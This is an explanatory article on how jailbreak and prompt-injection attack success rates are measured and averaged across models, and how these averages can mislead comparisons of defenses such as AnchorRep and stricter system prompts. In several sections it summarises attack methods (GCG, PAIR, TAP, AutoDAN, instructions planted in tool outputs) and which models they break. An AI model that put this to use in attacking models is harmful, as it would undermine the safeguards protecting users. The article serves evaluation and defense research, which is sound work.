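# How averaging attack and defense success rates across models misleads safety comparisons

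## What an attack success rate measures

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers who build jailbreaks, or defenses against them, usually summarize their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden behavior. They compare these rates, often after averaging them over several models, to argue that one model is safer than another or that a defense works.

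A typical claim of this kind is "our defense cuts average ASR from 52% to 30%." To interpret it, a reader needs to know:

- which models went into the average, and how each one did on its own
- which requests the researchers tested, how many, and whether complying with them would do any harm
- what attack they ran, and whether they tuned it against the defense or reused prompts written for undefended models
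- how many tries the attack had at each request
- who or what decided that a response was a success
- whether the 30% comes from one planned run or from the best of several

The claim is invented, but it resembles real ones. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) is about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model processes. It reports an average attack success rate across models of 73.2% before its defenses are applied and 8.7% after.

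### Basic terms and the formula

The target model is the language model under attack, with or without an added defense. Its name alone does not fully specify it, because the same model can be run under different setups. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran the well-known attack GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) against the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. GCG searches automatically for a string of text to add to the request. ASR ranged from 71% to 85% as they varied the template that wraps the user's message, the model's numerical precision and the filter on what the added string may contain. It was 47% without the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

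A harmful request is what the attacker wants from the model. The attack is the method for getting it, such as an added string, a role-play frame or a second model that keeps rewriting the prompt. The defense is whatever someone adds to stop the attack, such as extra training, a filter (or guard) in front of the model, a change to the prompt or a filter on the output. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. A benchmark is a fixed collection of requests, sometimes with its own judge, that lets different researchers run the same test. Most benchmarks are small; Beyer and colleagues put the commonly used safety datasets at 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

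Take *n* requests, and let *s*ᵢ equal 1 if the judge finds a success on request *i* and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

An attack that gets 52 of 100 requests through has an ASR of 52%.

The formula does not specify what unit to count. The same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time, which is why *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) treats the success rate as a property of a single prompt on a single model. An attacker can also collect several responses to each request. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) explain that researchers can then average over all the responses or count a request as broken if any response to it succeeds. Suppose an attack collects ten responses to each of 100 requests, and 100 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. If the harmful responses all come from the same ten requests, both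 rates are 10%. If each request yields one harmful response, the rate over responses is still 10%, but the rate over requests is 100%.

One table can include both rates per attempt and rates per request. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and divided confirmed successes by attempts. One family of attacks applied six fixed disguises to every request, for a total of 46,956 attempts. Against Opus 4.8, 80 of these succeeded, a rate of 0.17%. Calculated from the published counts, the rate per request would be between 0.18% and 1.02%, because the 80 successes could involve as few as 14 requests or as many as 80. Another attack in the table searches through a tree of candidate prompts, and each whole search counts as one attempt, so its 8.52% is a rate per request.

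In tests of AI agents, the attack may sit in a file or tool output that the agent never reads, so *MetaPI* (2026) reports two rates. Net ASR divides the successes by all attacks, while effective ASR leaves out attacks that the agent demonstrably never reached. With 100 attacks, 20 successes and 40 attacks never reached, net ASR is 20% and effective ASR is 33%. A defense that makes an agent open fewer files can therefore lower net ASR without making the agent better at resisting the attacks it reaches.

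### Defense success rate

Papers on defenses often report a defense success rate, for which higher is better, but the term is used for two different quantities. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defense, uses it for the percentage of adversarial prompts whose responses the judge, GPT-4o, rates as having blocked the harmful aim, which is 1 minus ASR. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, uses it for the share of already successful attacks that the defense corrects. If the defense creates no new successful attacks, this share equals the relative reduction in ASR (the fall in ASR divided by the ASR without the defense).

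The gap between the two can be very large when the attack rarely worked to begin with. *STShield* (2025), which describes a jailbreak detector, reports that ASR under one role-play attack fell from 4.50% to 2.40%. The table compares this with the other two claims. Its last three columns are calculated from the ASRs, though both papers also state the relative reduction.

| Claim | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | 1 minus ASR | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction |
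|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 52% | 30% | 70% | 22 | 42.3% |
| *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* | 73.2% | 8.7% | 91.3% | 64.5 | 88.1% |
| *STShield*, role-play attack | 4.50% | 2.40% | 97.6% | 2.1 | 46.7% |

The detector has the best result of the three when measured by 1 minus ASR, but it lowered ASR by the fewest percentage points because the undefended model already resisted 95.5% of the attacks.

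A defense that does nothing can still be credited with a high success rate. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text-only filter in front of a model that accepts images, then sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text. The filter blocked none of them. ASR was 4% with the filter and 6% without it, so a paper could report a defense success rate of 96%. The filter cannot have caused even the two-point difference, because this type of filter passes on whatever it does not block unchanged, so the model received the same input both times.

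Some papers use the same abbreviation, DSR, for quantities that don't involve judging harm. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024), DSR is the share of responses that contain a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. *DecipherGuard* (2025) counts the jailbreak prompts that a guardrail defends against. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses DSR to mean "detection success rate", the share of jailbreak prompts that its agents flag at the input or the output. None of these is 1 minus ASR because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out, a prompt that gets past a filter succeeds only if the model then produces something harmful.

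### The grid behind the number

Every attack success rate is calculated from a grid of yes-or-no verdicts. Each cell holds one judge's verdict on one model's response to one attack on one request. A defense paper has two such grids, one with the defense and one without.

Luo and Han ran 19 attacks on six models often used in earlier papers, with 100 harmful requests from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. The table below shows three rows of their results, in percent. Like GCG, DSN is an attack that researchers develop on one model and then transfer to others.

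| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 | 54.83 |
| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 | 49.67 |
| Plain request, no attack | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 | 30.00 |

Each attack had a budget of 15 queries per request, so a single entry can condense 1,500 responses and an average 9,000. Write *y* for the verdict on the *k*-th response of model *m* to request *i*. The average for one attack is then

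$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6}\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\;\max_{1\le k\le 15}\; y_{m,i,k}$$

This average takes the mean over models and requests and the maximum over attempts. The formula has no term for the judge because there was only one, the classifier that comes with the HarmBench benchmark. The averages for DSN and GCG are about five points apart, although on Llama 2 DSN succeeded on 97 requests and GCG on 42. The bottom row is a useful check on the invented claim. If a defense lowered GCG's average on this grid to 30%, attackers using GCG would do no better, on average, than if they had simply asked up to 15 times. Whether that is a good result depends on what one expects a defense to do.

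Other researchers collapse these dimensions differently. *TERM* takes the mean over seven attacks, while *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measures each adversarial text on 500 prompts and reports the highest rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues against reporting only an attack's best configuration, since other configurations succeed on requests where the best one fails. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) sampled one response per prompt, so it had no repeated attempts to combine, but it used two judges to score each response. Franco used five judge models and required four of them to agree.

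Some grids have an extra dimension for the source model, on which an attack is optimized before it is used on another model. In *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), the transfer ASR for each defended model pools 1,900 prompts from 19 source models, so a different selection of source models could give a different rate for the same defense.

Any of these choices can be reasonable. A maximum makes sense if the concern is a persistent attacker with many tools, and a mean if the question is how likely a typical attempt is to succeed. But these are different quantities, and papers report all of them as "ASR".

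### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Their answer draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, and starts by distinguishing an estimate from an estimand. The estimate is the test result, such as 52 successes on 100 requests. The estimand is the quantity researchers hope to learn from that result, such as the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a request from a much larger population.

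To define an estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues specify a threat model with three parts: a criterion for undesirable behavior, a distribution of requests, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has. A test uses a judge as a proxy for the criterion and a benchmark as a proxy for the distribution of requests. Researchers also have to say how they combine individual verdicts into success on a request, because that choice changes the estimand.

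Two conditions together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must themselves be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures are three-year survival rates from a randomized trial, the gap is evidence for the new treatment. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the gap is not evidence for the new treatment. Recruiting more patients would not help, because a significance test deals only with sampling error. They found a similar mismatch in a published jailbreak comparison, where one method counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while its rival had one response.

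Within a single defense paper, the 52% and the 30% are easier to compare because they usually share models, requests and judge. The comparison can still fail, for example if the researchers optimized an attack on the undefended model and then reused the same prompts against the defended one. The 30% is then the success rate of old prompts, which may be far below what an attacker who knew about the defense would achieve. There is little reason to expect rates from different papers to measure the same quantity. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness, because nobody has calibrated the requests about crime to be as difficult as the requests about adult content.

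The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the ASR must accurately measure its estimand. A judge that errs more often on one model's responses than on another's violates this condition, and so does a poor set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large published evaluation. With no attack, the success rate on these prompts ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B. Some prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten prompts under "political activities" would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. A high ASR on requests like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

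A measurement can be precise even when the definition behind it is bad. For example, one could define undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it almost perfectly. Repeating the same test also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark since the first test, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Different procedures can still support a fair comparison if they share a definition. A test of toxic speech in Canada, for instance, needs separate materials in English and French, but both can use the same definition of toxic speech.

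This standard is demanding, and much of the literature does not give readers enough information to apply it. In their review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and release code that does not include the ASR calculation.

They also acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to all adversarial testing. Much of it aims to find out whether a failure can happen at all, and one success is enough to show that. Against the model Fable 5, the fixed disguises in Franco's study produced 17 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. Comparing that rate with another paper's would raise all the problems above. But if the judges were right, each of the 17 is a harmful response that the model should not have given, and its developer can start work on the cause without knowing any rate. If there had been no successes, the weakness might still have existed,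 and a different attack might have found it.

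## What an average over models estimates

An ASR for a single model depends on the requests, the attack, the number of attempts and the judge. An average over several models also depends on which models the researchers put on the list. Suppose the list has *M* models, and write *b* for a model's ASR without a defense and *d* for its ASR with the defense. The average percentage-point reduction is

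$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(b_m - d_m)$$

This number needs no further justification as a description of the *M* models on the list. But readers usually take "the defense cuts ASR by 17 points" as a claim about language models in general, or at least about models like the ones tested. To support that claim, researchers need to specify a population of models and give some reason to think the tested ones represent it. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to say which population of requests a benchmark represents, and the same question applies to the models in an average.

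### How models get onto the list

Researchers mostly test models they can run. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) hosted five open models on one computer with 24 GB of memory and left out closed and frontier systems. The seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* have 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran on a local server. Wertheizer and colleagues' defense, AnchorRep, changes a model's weights, so they could only test models with open weights. The five models they tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, although the paper appeared in September 2026.

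These are sensible reasons for choosing a model, but they have little to do with how many people use it or how closely it resembles the models people do use. If researchers instead drew models at random from a defined population, such as all open chat models above some number of downloads, the sample mean would estimate the population mean, though five models would still be a very small sample.

The models that are easy to test can differ from current ones in ways that affect ASR. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that ASR generally fell for newer models, most clearly within a single family. An average over old models therefore tends to overstate how well the same attacks work on new ones. However, some smaller models had a lower ASR than larger ones because they could not follow complicated multi-step jailbreak instructions,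 so an average over small models may understate how well those attacks work on larger ones.

An average may also fail to describe any of the models it covers. *Systematic Evaluation* reports that plain harmful requests, with no attack, succeeded 7.7% of the time across its seven models. The rate was 46% on Mistral-7B, 4% on each of two others, and zero on the remaining four. The judge that produced these figures has not been checked against human labels, but a different judge would have to give very different figures for 7.7% to describe a typical model in the set.

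### AnchorRep under five adaptive attacks

AnchorRep is a small trained add-on that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second model, the anchor. It is mainly meant to stop attacks developed on one model from working on another. Wertheizer and colleagues report that, with AnchorRep, these transferred attacks succeed at most 1.1% of the time on each of their five models.

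The paper also reports a harder test using adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested. The attacker had full access to the defended model's weights and optimized each attack directly on that model. The five attacks, run on 100 prompts each, were GCG; embedding PGD, which alters the numerical form in which the model receives the text; AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts by genetic search; and PAIR and TAP, which have another language model rewrite the request. The paper gives the ASR for every attack on every model, with and without the defense. Many papers publish less, but readers need these figures to check what an average conceals.

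The table shows those rates in percent, without the defense and then with it. The last column is the plain mean of each row.

| Attack | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Qwen-1.5 | Phi-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 → 2 | 76 → 40 | 86 → 54 | 42 → 10 | 54 → 42 | 52.0 → 29.6 |
| Embedding PGD | 68 → 40 | 82 → 40 | 94 → 88 | 90 → 86 | 60 → 52 | 78.8 → 61.2 |
| PAIR | 50 → 0 | 76 → 66 | 54 → 40 | 20 → 18 | 48 → 38 | 49.6 → 32.4 |
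| AutoDAN | 4 → 0 | 76 → 2 | 48 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 76 → 64 | 40.8 → 15.2 |
| TAP | 50 → 42 | 58 → 58 | 70 → 56 | 14 → 12 | 48 → 48 | 48.0 → 43.2 |

AnchorRep lowers PAIR's mean success rate across the five models by 17.2 points. The reduction is 50 points on Llama-3 and 10, 14, 2 and 10 points on the other four models. Without Llama-3, the mean reduction is 9 points. It would be correct to report that AnchorRep cuts PAIR's success by 17 points on average, but four of the five models improved by less than that.

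The GCG row comes very close to the invented claim of a fall from 52% to 30%, and it shows how much the average depends on which models are tested. A paper that tested only Mistral and Vicuna would report a fall from 81% to 47%, or 34 points, while one that tested only Llama-3 and Phi-3 would report a fall from 28% to 22%, or 6 points. The defense and the attack would be the same in both papers, but a reader comparing them might well conclude that the first had a much better defense.

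Under PAIR the order reverses, and the defense does better on Llama-3 and Phi-3 than on Mistral and Vicuna. The average attack success rate falls by 30 points for Llama-3 and Phi-3, from 49% to 19%, but by only 12 points for Mistral and Vicuna, from 65% to 53%. A researcher could not correct for a favorable list of models by labeling some easy and others hard, because the labels would have to change with the attack.

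Leaving out each model in turn is a quick way to see how much an average depends on any single model. The next table does this for the reductions, in percentage points.

| Attack | Mean reduction | Median reduction | Mean reduction with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 22.4 | 32 | 19.0 to 28.0 |
| Embedding PGD | 17.6 | 8 | 11.5 to 21.0 |
| PAIR | 17.2 | 10 | 9.0 to 21.0 |
| AutoDAN | 25.6 | 12 | 13.5 to 32.0 |
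| TAP | 4.8 | 2 | 2.5 to 6.0 |

For four of the attacks, the median improvement is about half the mean or less, because one or two models improved far more than the others. Llama-3 improved most under PAIR, Mistral under AutoDAN and embedding PGD, and Vicuna under TAP. For GCG, the mean is below the median because Llama-3 started at a 2% attack success rate and had almost no room to improve.

None of this shows that AnchorRep works badly. Wertheizer and colleagues point out that it lowered ASR in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and raised it in none. In two of the other four, the undefended rate was already 2% or lower. Unlike the means, this count shows that the direction of the effect was consistent, even though its size was not.

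Generalizing from these five models is also difficult because they did not all receive quite the same defense. Wertheizer and colleagues compared several anchors for each model before choosing one, and they tuned the training strength separately because the right setting varied strongly between models. They publish a rule of thumb for picking the setting on a new model. The averages therefore describe AnchorRep after individual tuning, and someone who copied the settings from one model to another should not expect the same results.

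### Three uses of the same average

Readers use an average like this to answer at least three questions: whether the defense helps a typical model, whether it helps the model they run, and how much harm it would prevent across all use. In the PAIR results, the answer to each question is different.

The median reduction of 10 points is a better guide to a typical model than the mean of 17.2, because a single unusual model affects it less. Counting models is also useful, since it shows that AnchorRep lowered PAIR's success by at least 10 points on four of the five models and by 2 points on the other. These figures are weak evidence about models outside the list, which is short and not a random sample.

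A company that runs one model needs the results for that model. If it runs Phi-3, AnchorRep lowers ASR by 10 points under PAIR, by 12 under GCG and not at all under TAP, and the averages add nothing to this. If its model was not tested, the company can predict the result only very loosely, because the reductions range from 2 to 50 points.

For some defenses, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested SmoothLLM, which adds random character changes to a prompt to try to disrupt attacks. On Phi-4-14b, successful attacks rose from 24 to 38 in 100, while strongly aligned models showed no comparable change. The proposed explanation is that the noise can make a model comply if it was already close to doing so, but doesn't overcome a firm refusal. If so, including more models with borderline refusals would worsen the average even though the defense hadn't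 changed.

*Systematic Evaluation* found a similar split with a defense that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. Averaged over the two models, ASR fell from 47.5% to 32.5%, which would suggest a moderate benefit that neither model showed. The rise on Mistral is weak evidence, because it is a change from 10 to 12 successes in 20 prompts, and the paper treats it as provisional. Each model also did its own paraphrasing, so the paraphrases may have differed in quality. The paper advises anyone deploying a defense to test it on their own model, which seems right even if Mistral's rise is noise.

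Results for a specific model do not always carry over between papers either. In the same study, a self-reminder, which is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however they are framed, lowered ASR by 40 points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses with its own experiments, also found that self-reminders helped Llama substantially, but found a weaker effect on Mistral. *SoK* suggests that Mistral has less safety training for the reminder to reinforce. The two papers used different attacks, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a Mistral user who read only one of them would be too confident about how much a self-reminder helps.

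To estimate the harm prevented across all use, researchers would need to know how many attacks each model receives. If *N* is the number of attempts on a model and *h* the average harm from a success, the harm prevented is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} N_m\,h_m\,(b_m - d_m)$$

An unweighted average gives this answer, up to a constant, if every model receives the same number of attempts and every success does equal harm. Suppose instead that 80% of PAIR attempts go to Qwen-1.5 and 5% to each of the other four models. AnchorRep then lowers the overall success rate by 5.8 points. If the 80% go to Llama-3, it lowers the rate by 41.8 points, about seven times as much. The traffic shares are invented, but the reductions for each model are published.

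Even real traffic data would leave a problem, because attackers can switch models. An attacker who can choose among the five models will prefer the weakest, so the relevant number is the highest ASR among them. With AnchorRep on all five, the highest ASR under PAIR falls from 76% to 66%, both on Mistral. AnchorRep protects Llama-3 completely, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement, but this makes no difference to an attacker who would have used Mistral anyway.

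### Averages in the headlines of recent papers

Huang and Deng studied systems in which a logic solver works out an answer and a language model reports it to the user. An attacker plants text that tries to make the model report the opposite. As a defense, they wrote a stricter system prompt, which tells the model to treat such text as untrusted. Their main table of defense results averages over the five models and shows attack success falling from 61% to 14%. The text then gives each model separately:

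| Model | Without the stricter prompt | With it | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% | 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% | 27 |

This average is much more robust than the one for AnchorRep under PAIR. Every model improved by at least 27 points, and the mean reduction stays between about 42 and 52 points when any single model is left out. It is fair to say that the prompt helped these models against these attacks. But 14% describes the protected rate of Gemma and hardly any other model. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 started within a point of each other, and one ended with four times the ASR of the other. Huang and Deng call the protection strongly model dependent and warn against assuming it is uniform.

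The abstract of *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) also leads with averages over five models. The benchmark tests AI agents with planted false information, such as a made-up refund policy. One of the defenses, Progent, restricts the tool calls an agent can make. According to the abstract, it "still allows 15.4% attack success, close to 17.0% without a defense." On the individual models, ASR changed as follows:

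- DeepSeek V3.1: from 23.2% to 24.8%
- Kimi K2.5: from 17.4% to 14.4%
- Claude Sonnet 4: from 20.6% to 15.6%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: from 11.1% to 9.8%
- GLM-5: from 12.9% to 12.6%

The per-model results still support the abstract's conclusion, because no model improved by more than 5 points. But the average reduction of 1.6 points describes the individual models poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by about three times as much, and DeepSeek became slightly more vulnerable. As with the paraphrase defense, some of the variation may come from the defense itself, since each agent's own model wrote the policies that restricted it.

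Zhang, Bertran and colleagues report each model's result beside the mean and state that the mean is unweighted. They also give an uncertainty range for the mean, which they calculated by resampling the 90 test cases while keeping the same five models. The range therefore shows how much the mean might vary with different test cases, but not with different models.

A second defense in the same paper, called Sandwich, repeats the user's request after each tool result. It lowered average ASR by 6.6 points, to 10.4%, and lowered ASR on each of the five models by between 3.1 and 10.0 points, so the average is a reasonable summary here. The two averages alone don't show that Sandwich helped every model and the first defense did not.

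AnchorRep's paper reports that aggregate ASR fell from 5.3% to 2.7% in a test of transferred GCG attacks on prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, with the largest fall on Mistral. The appendix shows ASR falling from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral, staying at 0.4% on Llama-3, and rising from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen-1.5. Without Mistral, the average would fall only from 3.7% to about 2.9%. The rise on Qwen-1.5 corresponds to five more successes in 500 attacks, so it may well be chance. Still, it fits poorly with the paper's remark that the reduction grows with baseline vulnerability, because Qwen-1.5 had the second-highest baseline of the five models.

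Some papers report each model separately instead of giving a headline average. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. One trains the model's internal activations and the other its output. The paper plots results for five reasoning models separately. Against an attacker trained to plant instructions in the input, the activation method protected better on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, and neither method held up on Gemma-4-E4B-it. A Gemma user can act on this last result, which an average over the five models would have hidden.

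### When an average is sound

An average over models is sound when every attack or defense is tested on the same fixed list and the claim is about that list. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working code, and reports 30 attacks run on the same 10 models with the same requests and the same judge. If one attack has a higher mean than another in this setting, the reason cannot be that they were tested on different models. The estimand is the mean over those 10 models, which don't need to represent any others for the comparison to hold. The list mixes old models such as Llama 2 with newer ones such as GPT-5.1, so it would be a doubtful guide to the systems people use in late 2026, but it can still be used to compare attacks.

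Likewise, if a defense paper keeps its list of models unchanged, a fall in the mean ASR is a real fall for that list. Each model's ASR is fairly noisy with 100 prompts, and a mean over several models is usually steadier. A mean over a list chosen in advance is also harder to manipulate than a single result picked afterwards, such as the best one.

But a ranking based on a fixed list of models holds only for that list. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 requests. By the strictest written criteria they applied, persuasive rewriting of the request had the highest mean ASR, at 52.7%. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, had 37.3%. Persuasive rewriting led because of Vicuna, where it succeeded on all 50 requests and DeepInception succeeded on 16. DeepInception did better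 on both of the other models, and without Vicuna its mean is 40%, compared with 29% for persuasive rewriting. The reversal comes entirely from removing one model, though neither ranking is a clean comparison because the two attacks had different numbers of attempts.

A small average difference can result from large individual differences that cancel out. Fang and colleagues checked their code by comparing the ASR of each reproduced attack with the figure in the original paper. The mean deviation was only +0.26 points, which they present as a sign of high fidelity. But individual deviations ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their mean absolute value was 5.7. These are averages over attacks, but differences can cancel in the same way in an average over models. A defense that lowers ASR by 20 points on half the models and raises it by 20 on the other half has a mean effect of zero.

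Averages are also sound when the weights reflect actual use. A company that offers three models and logs the attacks on each can weight each model's reduction in attack success rate by the number of attacks on that model, so a model that receives 90% of the attacks counts for 90% of the average. The result estimates how much the defense would lower the share of all these attacks that succeed, provided attackers don't change their behavior.

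## Baseline robustness and the scale of comparison

The average reduction in ASR depends on which models are tested, partly because they start from different baselines. A model with an ASR of 2%, like Llama-3 under GCG in AnchorRep's tests, can improve by at most 2 percentage points, while one at 86%, like Vicuna, can improve by up to 86. A small reduction can therefore mean either that the defense had little effect or that few attacks succeeded without it, and an average in percentage points does not distinguish between the two.

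Statisticians call this a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end of the scale, and it mostly distorts comparisons between attacks. In Luo and Han's tests, plain requests already succeeded 83% of the time on Vicuna, so an attack could add at most 17 points, while on Llama 2 it could add up to 93. A ceiling can also hide a defense that works. If an attack eventually gets every request through with or without the defense, ASR is 100% both times, even if the defense makes each success take ten times as many tries.

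### Three measures of improvement

With *b* and *d* again standing for a model's ASR without and with the defense, three common ways to express the improvement are

$$\text{percentage-point reduction} = b - d$$

$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{b-d}{b} = 1 - \frac{d}{b}$$

$$\text{log-odds change} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{d}{1-d}$$

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an ASR of 80% means odds of 4 and an ASR of 60% means odds of 1.5. A defense that lowers the ASR from 80% to 60% therefore divides the odds by 2.67. The log-odds change is the natural logarithm of that factor, or 0.98.

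Whether two improvements count as equal depends on the measure. For each measure, the table shows how far the rates of two other models would have to fall to match a fall from 80% to 60%.

| Measure | Fall from 80% to 60% | Equal fall from 30% | Equal fall from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 points | to 10% | impossible |
| Relative reduction | 25% | to 22.5% | to 3% |
| Log-odds change | 0.98 | to 13.8% | to 1.5% |

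Near zero, the log-odds change behaves much like the relative reduction because the odds and the probability are almost equal. Near 100%, the two measures differ. A fall from 99% to 96% is as large in log-odds as a fall from 4% to 1%, but the relative reduction is 3% in the first case and 75% in the second.

The choice of scale changes which model appears to benefit more from Huang and Deng's stricter system prompt. The prompt lowered ASR by 30 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, from 54%, and by 27 on Qwen-2.5-14B, from 28%. But the relative reduction was larger on Qwen (96% against 56%), as was the change in log-odds (3.65 against 1.31).

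The choice of scale does not affect how defenses rank on a single model. With *b* fixed, all three measures rise as *d* falls, so they put the defenses in the same order. The choice also does not matter if one defense has the lower ASR on every model tested. It can change the ranking when each defense does better on some of the models and the results are averaged.

### A worked example

Three hypothetical models have baseline ASRs of 80%, 30% and 4%. Defense A halves the ASR of the weakest model and barely changes the others. Defense B lowers the ASR of all three. In each of the last three columns, A's figure comes before B's.

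| Baseline | ASR with A | ASR with B | Points (A / B) | Relative reduction (A / B) | Log-odds change (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 / 20 | 50% / 25% | 1.79 / 0.98 |
| 30% | 28% | 15% | 2 / 15 | 6.7% / 50% | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| 4% | 4% | 1% | 0 / 3 | 0% / 75% | 0 / 1.42 |
| Mean: 38.0% | 24.0% | 25.3% | 14.0 / 12.7 | 19% / 50% | 0.63 / 1.10 |

A has the lower mean ASR and therefore the larger mean reduction in points, since both defenses start from the same mean of 38%. B is better on two of the three models and has the larger mean relative reduction and mean log-odds change. A paper proposing A could accurately report a mean ASR of 24.0% in its abstract, while a paper proposing B could accurately report that its defense cuts ASR by 50% on average, against 19% for A.

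A wins in points because its 40-point drop on the weakest model exceeds B's combined 38-point drop on all three. B's lead in log-odds also depends on a single model, the one that starts at 4%. Without it, the mean log-odds changes are nearly equal, at 0.945 for A and 0.934 for B. Under B, that model's rate falls from 4% to 1%, a difference of three requests if the test used 100, which could easily be chance. B still leads in relative reduction without that model, by 37.5% to 28%.

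### Averaging ratios

"Cuts ASR by 50% on average" is ambiguous because there are two ways to average a relative reduction. The first is to calculate the reduction for each model and take the mean, which gives 19% for A and 50% for B. The second is to average the ASRs across models and calculate a single reduction from those means. A's mean ASR falls from 38.0% to 24.0%, a reduction of 36.8%, and B's falls from 38.0% to 25.3%, a reduction of 33.3%. The second method therefore ranks A above B, reversing the order given by the first.

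The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of each model's relative reduction, with the baseline as the weight:

$$\frac{\sum_m (b_m - d_m)}{\sum_m b_m} = \sum_m \frac{b_m}{\sum_j b_j}\cdot\frac{b_m - d_m}{b_m}$$

In the example, the weakest model gets 70% of the weight, the middle one 26% and the most robust one 3.5%. A reader who calculates a relative reduction from two headline averages gives the models these weights, probably without meaning to.

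Computer scientists had a similar debate in the 1980s about how to summarize a computer's speed across several test programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued against taking the arithmetic mean of normalized results, which are results divided by those of a reference machine. The same problem arises when a paper averages a new defense's ASRs relative to a rival's. Suppose defense C leaves two models at 10% and 40%, and defense D leaves both at 20%. Relative to D, C's ASRs are 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so C looks 25% worse. Relative to C, D's ASRs are 2 and 0.5, so D looks 25% worse. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*-th root. Here it is exactly 1 whichever defense is the reference.

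Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". A computer's owner cares about the total time it needs for its work, and the geometric mean can rank computers in the opposite order. In an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, with three processors and two weighted programs, the processor with the longest total time had the best geometric mean. Smith advised combining the raw times first and normalizing afterwards, which for attack success rates means using the ratio of means.

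Smith's argument works because times in seconds can be added to give a meaningful total. Counts of successful attacks can be too, so combining results across models before taking the ratio is the better method for a company that can weight its models by their traffic. When a paper lists models without weights, the total doesn't correspond to anyone's workload, so this argument for the ratio of means is much weaker.

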